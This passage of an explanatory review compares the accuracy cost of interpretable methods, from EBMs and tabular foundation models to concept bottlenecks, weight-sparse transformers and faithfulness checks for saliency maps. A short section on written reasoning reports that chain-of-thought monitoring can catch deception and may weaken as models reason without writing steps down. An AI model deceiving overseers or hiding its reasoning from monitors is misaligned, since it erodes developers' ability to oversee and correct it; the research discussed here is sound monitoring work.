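The leaderboard does not include short decision trees. Of the interpretable models it does include, the EBM has a graph for every feature and the linear model has a weight for every feature. The results therefore do not show how much accuracy would be lost by using a model as small as the three-rule list for the COMPAS data.

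### The gap in percentage points

Accuracy is easier to understand than Elo. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports the average accuracy of many methods on four collections of classification datasets. The methods include TabICLv2, another tabular foundation model.

| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
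|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

On average, weighted by the number of datasets, the EBM trails CatBoost by about 1.1 points and TabICLv2 by about 3.5, while logistic regression trails CatBoost by about six. Choosing an EBM over logistic regression can therefore affect accuracy more than choosing an opaque model over an EBM. The pneumonia team of the 1990s, which had to fall back on logistic regression, would probably lose much less accuracy with an EBM today.

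On 119 regression datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues found that the EBM's average error was 12% higher than CatBoost's and 25% higher than TabICLv2's. This result agrees with TabArena's finding that EBMs lose more accuracy in regression than in classification, and it is based on many more datasets.

The team limited the classification tables to 1,600 training rows. This probably suits foundation models, which first became competitive on small tables, and it gives boosted trees less data to learn complicated patterns from. The team also used the comparison to introduce its own method, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* warns that such comparisons can unintentionally favour the new method. This bias is less of a concern for the gap between the EBM and CatBoost, since neither is the team's own method.

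### What tabular foundation models changed

Like TabPFN, other tabular foundation models are trained in advance on artificial tables and need no further training on the user's data. Cheng and colleagues generated the tables for their model, TabAbax, with a program that draws a random network of causes and effects and calculates each variable as a random function of its causes. The program uses some of the variables as columns and one as the outcome. The neural network is then trained to predict the outcomes of some rows from the other rows.

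Training the models in advance makes them more accurate but also harder to analyse. Training LightGBM on hospital records produces trees specific to those records, and an analyst could, given enough time, search them for splits on asthma. TabAbax has about 29 million weights, and none of them contains anything about the hospital. If it predicts a lower risk for asthmatics, it derives that pattern from the patient records each time it runs, so an analyst would have to look for the pattern in the network's outputs or activations.

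Foundation models overtook the alternatives quickly. When TabArena started in 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that boosted trees were still strong contenders, that well-tuned neural networks had caught up with them, and that foundation models excelled on smaller datasets. The first version of TabPFN could handle about 1,000 rows, and the current one can handle a million. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, every entry in TabArena's top ten by September 2026 was either a foundation model or an automated system that combines many models. Choosing an EBM now means losing more accuracy than before because the best alternative has improved.

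The loss in accuracy may be smaller in real use than on the leaderboard, because TabArena draws its training and test cases at random from the same table. The newer BeyondArena benchmark also includes tasks whose test cases come from a later period or from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Kumo-Tabular should beat tuned LightGBM on about 96% of datasets in TabArena but about 83% in BeyondArena. Prior Labs acknowledges that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do best on BeyondArena's very large tables and on those with test cases from later periods or new groups. In the comparison by Eisenberg and colleagues, the EBM was level with CatBoost on BeyondArena and 1.4 points behind TabICLv2, the smallest gap of the four collections.

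Noise may also affect the accuracy gap. The program that generates synthetic tables for TabAbax discards those whose outcome is too hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues warn that this may make the model weaker on noisy data with faint patterns, which they say describes many real datasets. Rudin's group expects simple models to do well on such data. The published averages don't separate noisy datasets from clean ones, so we can't tell from them whether the gap closes on noisy data.

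### Attempts to close the gap

Several teams have tried to make part of a neural network's calculation readable without losing accuracy. They report good accuracy, but the designs differ a great deal in how much of the calculation a person can read.

**KernelICL.** Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, with a weighted average of known outcomes:

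predicted probability = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if past case *i* had the outcome and 0 otherwise. The weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for cases that the network represents as more similar to the new one. A doctor could see which earlier patients a prediction is based on and how much each one counts.

On 55 datasets from the TALENT collection, the best version of KernelICL was 82.88% accurate, against 83.05% for a single run of TabICL. TabICL normally averages 32 runs, which raises its accuracy to 83.33% and widens the gap to 0.45 points. In tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, a version of KernelICL trailed the newer TabICLv2 by between 0.5 and 4.6 points, depending on the dataset collection.

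A list of similar patients is readable only if it is short, but shortening it lowers accuracy. Miftachov and colleagues measure its length by the *perplexity* of the weights, exp(−Σ *w*ᵢ log *w*ᵢ), which equals 5 when five cases share the weight equally. In the most accurate version, the perplexity was about 29% of the number of training cases, so with 1,000 past patients, each prediction would rest on the equivalent of 290 of them. Another version gives equal weight to a fixed number of nearest cases. When that number was tuned for accuracy, it was 12% of the training cases, and accuracy was 82.79%. With only five cases, few enough for a person to examine, accuracy fell to 81.28%, about two points below the usual TabICL.

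The list also doesn't show why the network treats two patients as similar, because the network compares them using 512 numbers per patient that have no individual meaning. The team could study this only indirectly. On a diabetes dataset, the five nearest cases closely resembled the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index, which doctors consider the main risk factors.

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a small neural network for tabular data. It first trains an ordinary network, then trains the autoencoder on the activations of the network's last hidden layer. The prediction is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. A separate program labels each feature by looking for a short rule that describes the training cases in which the feature is most active.

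Elhadri and colleagues measured performance on seven datasets with the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every category equally. XNNTab matched or slightly beat the ordinary network on six datasets and trailed it by 0.001 on the seventh. XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, beat XNNTab on six of the seven, mostly by less than 0.02, but on a large forest-cover dataset XGBoost scored 0.942 and XNNTab 0.878. XNNTab also outperformed logistic regression and single decision trees on nearly every dataset. The study did not compare it with an EBM, which would have been a harder test.

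A person can read the weighted sum exactly, because it is the calculation the model performs. The rules that explain what the features mean are less reliable. In census data, one feature's rule describes unmarried people aged 37 or under with limited education, but this covers only 61% of the cases in which the feature is highly active. For some features, the program finds no rule, yet the model still uses them. The average number of active features per prediction ranges from about three for spam emails to 115 for forest cover, and few people could follow a sum of 115 terms.

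**Local linear models.** Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL³, uses TabICLv2 to build a separate linear formula for each new case. It first runs TabICLv2 on the training cases, hiding each case's own outcome, and fits one shared linear formula to the resulting predictions. For a new patient, it finds the 400 training cases that TabICLv2 represents as most similar and fits a second formula to the errors the shared one makes on them. Adding the two gives the patient's own formula:

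score = baseline + Σ weight × (patient's value − average value)

Across the 386 classification results, TICL³ scored 1.1 points lower than TabICLv2 and beat CatBoost in 266. It was also more accurate than CatBoost and the EBM in regression.

The formula gives each feature's exact contribution to the score, but it does not show how a feature affected the choice of the 400 similar cases or the weights fitted to them. Asthma could have a weight of zero in a patient's formula and still have determined which earlier patients the method used. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a small change in a patient's record can change which cases are used and substantially alter the explanation.

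TICL³ is better suited to explaining single decisions than to reviewing a model before release. Only its shared formula applies to everybody, and on ten datasets that formula was 76.1% accurate alone and 89.9% accurate after the local corrections. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from formulas that change from patient to patient. A developer using an EBM can read one asthma term and know its effect on every patient's score, apart from any paired terms. With TICL³, the developer would have to collect the asthma weights from thousands of formulas and might still miss how asthma affects which cases are chosen.

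Eisenberg and colleagues also created four artificial tasks in which they knew which features had determined each outcome. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the largest weights in TICL³'s formulas identified those features. TICL³ averaged 0.54, while LIME, applied to the opaque TabICLv2, scored about 0.71. The test measures whether a method finds the true causes in the data, not whether it describes a model faithfully. Still, the readable formulas identified those causes less well than an explanation of an opaque model did, as Breiman would have expected.

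### Whether people understand readable models better

Comparisons of accuracy assume that interpretable models are easier to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this assumption in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using two public-policy tasks. One was to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to identify houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. In each task, the authorities could act on only a quarter of the students or houses.

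The team trained three opaque and four readable kinds of model and measured their performance in two ways:

| Task | Measure | Best opaque model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students | Precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses | Precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

Precision in the top quarter is the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases the model ranks highest. If assessors inspect the 250 highest-ranked houses out of 1,000, they would find about 213 expensive ones using the opaque model and 195 using the readable model. A readable model can therefore perform almost as well as an opaque one by one measure and noticeably worse by another, so a developer should choose the measure that matches the planned use before comparing models.

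To measure understanding, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each participant used one opaque and one readable model, and received an overview listing each model's most important features. For the readable model, they also saw the linear formula or the tree diagram. For the opaque model, some also saw SHAP values and others saw nothing more. All participants then had to predict the model's output for a new student or house and name the model's most important feature overall.

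On average, participants did no better with the readable models on either task, and they found those models more confusing. Those who saw a tree diagram often named the feature at the top, even when another mattered more. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded people. In the student task, participants were best at predicting the output of the opaque model without SHAP values.

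The team concluded that an opaque model can be both the most accurate and the most explainable. The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because participants worked with a random forest rather than XGBoost, the most accurate opaque model. For houses, the random forest and the decision tree both had 78% precision in the top quarter. Some participants also misread the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the particular student or house they were shown.

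The results show that publishing a tree or a formula doesn't guarantee that its users will understand it. They provide less evidence about developers, because the participants spent about ten minutes on the whole survey and nobody asked them to look for faults. Someone could correctly name the most important feature in the pneumonia model without learning how asthma affected its predictions.

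## How much performance explainability costs in image and language models

An additive model suits hospital records because each column means something by itself, unlike a single pixel or word fragment. Drawing a curve for each of the 50,000 pixels in a small photograph would therefore explain nothing. To make an image or language network readable, developers have to redesign it, for example by routing its predictions through named concepts or by removing most of its connections. This has usually lowered the accuracy of image models by a few percentage points. In language models, the main drawback has been the extra computing required, which can be enormous.

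### Concept bottleneck models for images

A *concept bottleneck model* classifies a picture in two steps. A network first estimates how likely it is that each concept on a fixed list is present, such as "red breast" or "long bill". A second, simple model then predicts the label from those estimates alone:

**ĉ** = *g*(*x*)

*ŷ* = *f*(**ĉ**)

Here *x* is the picture, **ĉ** is the list of concept estimates and *ŷ* is the predicted label. Suppose *f* calculates a bird's cardinal score as 2.0 × red + 1.5 × crest − 1.0 × long bill. Estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 2.9. A birdwatcher who sees no crest can set that estimate to zero, which lowers the score to 1.7. The network *g* remains opaque, so nobody can see which pixels led to the crest estimate.

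Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues introduced the modern concept bottleneck model in 2020. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 112 concepts. An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds correctly. The bottleneck model reached 80.1% when they trained its two steps (predicting the concepts, then the species) together, and 76.0% when they trained them separately. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were ten clinical signs of arthritis, the bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on how well the concepts cover the task. Radiologists already grade knees by signs like these, but 112 concepts may not be enough to separate 200 species.

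Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so in 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues had a language model propose the concepts and an existing image-and-text model score them. On ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 categories, their bottleneck model was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network it was built on. Image networks have improved a lot since then, so the gap of about four points is more informative than the accuracies.

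Concept estimates can also carry hidden extra information, a problem called *leakage*. When developers train both steps together, they reward the model for correct labels as well as correct concepts:

total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

Suppose two species both have red breasts. The model can set "red breast" to 0.91 for one and 0.96 for the other. Both estimates correctly indicate a red breast, so the concept loss hardly changes, but the second step can use the difference to tell the species apart. Eight such adjustments, each with two possible values, could label 256 species, and a person reading the estimates would see eight ordinary concepts without noticing the code.

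Leakage makes it harder to measure how much performance a model loses by being explainable, because it improves accuracy by making the model less readable. It may account for some of the four points that Koh and colleagues gained by training both steps together. Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 before the second step, but rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as a 60% chance that a blurred bird has a crest.

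### Forcing most of a language model's weights to zero

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model needs, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried simplifying a model's connections first and looking for concepts afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. The paper is in the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

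After each training update, their software keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 would keep only 0.9 and −0.7. Training starts without a limit, then gradually tightens it, usually over the first half of the run. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. In most parts of the network, the team also kept only about a quarter of the activations.

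The layers of such a model pass information through a shared list of numbers, whose positions are called *residual channels*. In an ordinary, or *dense*, model, every neuron reads from and writes to all the channels. In the sparse models, each neuron connects to only a few, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many channels and neurons.

To test whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. Their search gives every *node* a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The search then adjusts the switches to minimise

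task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

Switching a node off means freezing it at its average activation, a form of ablation. The team compared circuits at a fixed task loss, normally 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. They measured a circuit's size by its number of *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

### The circuit that closes a string

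In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw on a whiteboard:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
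3. A positive signal there makes a double mark more likely, and a negative signal makes a single mark more likely.

This circuit does the task almost perfectly when all the other nodes are frozen. Across the tasks, removing only the circuit's nodes severely damages performance.

The main parts of the circuit, two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, so these parts may also have other functions. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on ordinary code, only some kept exactly the same meaning.

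Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens (the words and symbols a model reads) give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. When the researchers tried longer lists, the complete model made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

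These are favourable examples, since the team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly understandable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

### The price in computing

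Averaged across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. For a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. This agrees with the formal argument for a conflict, because sparse networks of a given size are a subset of all networks of that size. A *larger* sparse network falls outside that set, so it can match the smaller dense network's performance. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits.

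Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Comparing models of equal loss leaves out this difference, and the sparse model would be much worse if both had the same computing budget.

Most of the zeros save no computing because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion in its general-purpose circuits. The nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, so the processor either multiplies blocks that are almost all zeros or uses the slower circuits. Training requires extra computing because the software also has to calculate updates for the zeroed weights to determine which to restore. Many neurons also stop being active during training and are wasted.

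Better software could recover some of this lost efficiency, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because fetching scattered weights one by one needs extra wiring. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas even a small modern language model has billions. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. In a post on the LessWrong forum, Leo Gao (leogao, 2025) describes the main aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as the 2020 model GPT-3.

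The team also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation marks from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. This approach would let developers release the efficient dense model, but they would again depend on one model accurately representing another.

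Even a circuit extracted from a sparse model may not match what the complete model does. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence of this mismatch. If it is right, the 16-fold reduction overstates how much the extra computing improves readability.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains one task, but a developer looking for unknown faults wants to know what every part of the network does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to explain single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, one weight affected predictions around speech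 words such as "called" and "shouted".

They then restored the weight only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the rule recovers 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 80% of the effect. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. It may apply to at most half of the text, because a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect without explaining it.

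| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity roughly doubled the share of explainable weights on the easier test and raised it sixfold on the stricter one. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the stricter test, so a developer would still have no short explanation for most of the weights that matter. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

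### Limiting active neurons instead of weights

Restricting the number of active neurons may make a network readable with less loss of performance. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of the MLP layers and the number of neurons in each layer that could be active at once. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and uses only eight of them for each token.

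The team scored each neuron by how well a language model's description of it predicted its activity in new passages, much as researchers score autoencoder features. The main model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in a dense model with the same loss on new text and 0.5 for guessing. Typical predictions needed few neurons, and the circuits the team extracted had a median of 12.

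The sparse model had to be eight times as wide as the dense one to reach the same loss. Across all their models, the researchers found that the loss approximately followed

loss = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015

where *M* is the relative width of the layers and *K* is the number of active neurons. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider brings it back down. This is a far smaller price than the one for sparse weights. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that large models could avoid much of the extra computing, as some existing designs already use only part of a very wide network at a time. Their own design still has to calculate all 8,192 signals to find the eight largest. The models are also tiny, with five layers and a diet of simple stories, so the formula may not hold for models that write software.

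### The performance lost in a reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder produces readable features without retraining the language model, so using one for analysis does not reduce the model's performance. However, the features do not capture everything in the model's activations. Researchers can measure how much is missing by replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much the model's predictions change.

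A common measure is

share of loss recovered = (loss with the layer removed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer removed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, removing the layer raises it to 10.0, and using the reconstruction instead raises it to only 2.3. The reconstruction avoids 7.7/8.0, or 96%, of the increase in loss. Removing a whole layer is so destructive that almost any reconstruction would score well on this measure. A loss of 2.3 might be no better than that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

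In 2024, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI replaced activations at one point in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Users would never receive this weaker model, but a developer who relied only on the features to explain GPT-4 would miss much of what made it better than its predecessors.

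As in the tests on artificial activations, a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on one layer of their sparse model, whose true components they knew. They gave it the correct number of features and the correct number of active features. Its normalised squared error was 0.038, but the average similarity between the true directions and their closest matches was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which also learns from the layer's input, had an error of 0.010 and a similarity of 0.71.

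Analysts may sometimes be able to avoid reconstructions. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits. A neuron's activation is part of the model's original calculation, so using it introduces no reconstruction error, though the neuron may still be hard to label.

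### Language models with a concept layer

Guide Labs, an American start-up, has built the largest test of concept bottlenecks in language. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a layer between the main network and the final step that chooses a token. The network estimates how strongly each concept is present, and the layer adds up a learned direction for each concept in proportion to those estimates. Every token's score, before the software converts scores to probabilities, is then a sum:

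score of token *y* = Σ *w*ᵢ × (**v**ᵢ · **u**_y)

Here *w*ᵢ is the strength of concept *i*, **v**ᵢ is its direction and **u**_y is the direction for token *y*. If "medicine" has a strength of 0.9 and the dot product of its direction with the direction for "patient" is 2.0, the concept adds 1.8 to the score for "patient". A developer can remove exactly 1.8 from the score by setting the strength to zero.

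Training needs text with concept labels, which Guide Labs supplies for whole passages, not for each token. The model estimates a probability *p*ₜ that a concept is present at each token *t*, and training compares the label with the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − Π (1 − *p*ₜ)

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 64%.

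No list of labels could cover everything in language. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that produces its output through about 33,000 *known* concepts taken from labels, about 100,000 *discovered* concepts that the model finds during training, and a *residual* that carries whatever is left. On new text, more than 84% of the contribution to token scores came through the concepts, and removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes discovered concepts, which nobody defined in advance. In image models, leakage hides extra information inside named concepts. Steerling routes much of that information separately, which is more transparent but still leaves developers with a great deal to interpret.

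Ismail and colleagues compared ordinary models with concept models that had the same main network and training data, at three sizes and in two designs. The two kinds of model had almost the same average accuracy on five benchmarks throughout training. The researchers call the difference a "fixed tax", meaning a small penalty that doesn't grow with the model.

A longer report from August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), fitted curves to the losses of such pairs. Among models that write one token at a time, ten times as much computing reduced the loss by about 13% for ordinary models and 15% for concept models. The figure for concept models is exaggerated because the list of concepts was the same size in every model, so it took up a large share of the smallest models and made them unusually weak. The difference therefore doesn't show that concept models will eventually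 overtake ordinary ones.

The effect on performance is less certain at full size. The curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B at 48.2% and DeepSeek 7B at 49.3%, but behind LLaMA3 8B at 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. These models all used at least twice as much computation as Steerling and were trained on different data. Steerling also lost accuracy on knowledge questions because of an unsuitable training schedule, which was unrelated to concepts. These comparisons show that a concept model can be reasonably capable, but they don't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Comparing Steerling with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would be a better test.

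### Whether the concepts are useful in practice

A small loss in performance is worth accepting only if the concepts help developers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Steerling-8B on 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an overdose. The model detected 51 of the hazards. The researchers then changed the strengths of 20 known concepts associated with each type of hazard, focusing on 132 hazardous cases written by a doctor.

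| Change | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

The difference between hazard concepts and random ones was not statistically significant. Setting the hazard concepts to zero worked best of the five strengths tested, which is the opposite of what their names suggest. The changes seem to have disturbed the model's answers without correcting its reasoning about hazards. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of concept strengths were below 0.01, and concluded that the known concepts contributed very little to the model's behaviour.

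That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Guide Labs' 84%, but both findings can be true if discovered concepts have most of the influence on the model's output. The test also has weaknesses. Basu and colleagues searched the answers for keywords, which can miss a correct warning in unexpected wording. The February release was a base model, without the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Guide Labs also trained Steerling to respond when a concept's direction is added earlier in the network, whereas Basu and colleagues overwrote the strengths in the concept layer itself.

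*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used Steerling's concepts to study why the model became overconfident on 45 medical prompts after seeing certain examples. The concepts that changed most concerned general procedures and reasoning, not medicine. This explanation may be accurate, since overconfidence is not a medical topic, but a developer would struggle to turn such broad concepts into a specific fix.

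### Written reasoning

Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This *written reasoning*, also called a chain of thought, is the easiest explanation for a developer to read because it is in ordinary language. It takes more computing time, since the model has to run again for every token. A 100-token answer preceded by 2,000 tokens of reasoning takes 21 times as many tokens as the answer alone. But the extra steps usually make answers to hard problems more accurate, so developers have gained both performance and a readable explanation.

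Models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring their behaviour. OpenAI considers it useful for noticing behaviour such as deception, but calls full reliance on it "brittle". In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers can't easily avoid this side effect, because better pretraining also makes models more capable.

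As models improve, they can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, so the text they produce may show less of their reasoning. Developers who want to keep the reasoning readable might have to spend computation on steps the model no longer needs, or choose a less capable model that relies more on written steps. Nobody has yet reliably measured how much extra computation or lost capability this would involve.

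## Whether explanations describe the model accurately

A model's written reasoning can read well but omit much of what produced the answer. SHAP values, LIME weights and saliency maps may be similarly incomplete. Developers who keep an accurate but opaque model and explain it afterwards avoid the trade-off between explainability and performance only if the explanations describe the model correctly; if not, they have given up explainability without noticing.

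### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computes, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that confusing the two is dangerous. Its example is a program that learns from human-written explanations to give a reason for each of a model's decisions. The reasons will sound human because the program learned to imitate people, but they may not match what the model computes. DARPA's idea of a second network that explains bird identifications in sentences carries the same risk.

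Developers therefore can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it makes sense. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia networks would probably have shown asthma lowering the risk, which looks medically absurd. An explanation that left asthma out would have seemed more plausible but been less useful.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps show what an image network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so maps that show this learning should change. They randomised one large network in 17 stages, starting at the output, and compared the maps at each stage.

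Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that computes gradients but discards negative values as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same maps throughout the test. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed.

With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative credits stopped matching the original almost at once. The method multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture's shapes show through even when the gradients are meaningless.

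In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. They also found that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using any model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that turned the weights into noise would also pass. The result also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the right answer was known. Both plain and Guided Backpropagation passed on these images. Researchers still use randomisation as a basic check. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025),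 for instance, a newer design's maps passed by changing a lot when the weights were randomised.

### Deleting and inserting features

A more direct approach is to test what an explanation implies about the model's behaviour. In a *deletion test*, software removes features one at a time, starting with those given the most credit, and reruns the model after each removal. If the credits are right, the score should fall quickly. An *insertion test* starts with an empty input and adds the features in the same order, and the score should rise quickly if the credits are right.

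For explanations that pick out a few important words, researchers use one-step versions:

comprehensiveness = score(whole text) − score(text without the chosen words)

sufficiency = score(whole text) − score(chosen words alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a model gives a review containing "awful", "terrible" and "refund" a 0.95 probability of being negative.

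| Chosen word | Score for the word alone | Score without the word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| "refund" | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Sufficiency suits a developer who wants to know whether a cue can trigger a prediction by itself, and comprehensiveness suits one who wants to know whether the prediction would survive without the cue. In a text containing "awful", "terrible" and "refund", "awful" can be the better explanation by sufficiency and "refund" by comprehensiveness, because deleting "awful" matters little while "terrible" remains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Each can also conflict with *infidelity*, which measures how badly an explanation's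 credits predict the effects of many changes to the input. They conclude that the intended use should justify the choice of test.

Checking that an explanation's credits add up to the change in the model's output is no substitute for testing whether the explanation describes the model accurately. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to make the credits add up pass this check automatically.

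Removing features also creates inputs unlike any in the training data. An image network may never have been trained on a photograph with half its pixels greyed out, and few reviews consist of the single word "refund". The model's score may fall because the input is unusual rather than because the removed part mattered.

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a benchmark from 2019, removes the supposedly important features from the data and trains a new model on what remains, so that the model is tested on the kind of inputs it learned from. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), ROAR showed that many popular methods rated importance no better than random choice did. However, ROAR tests the new model, not the original. If two features carry the same information, the new model can use the remaining one even if the original relied entirely on the removed one.

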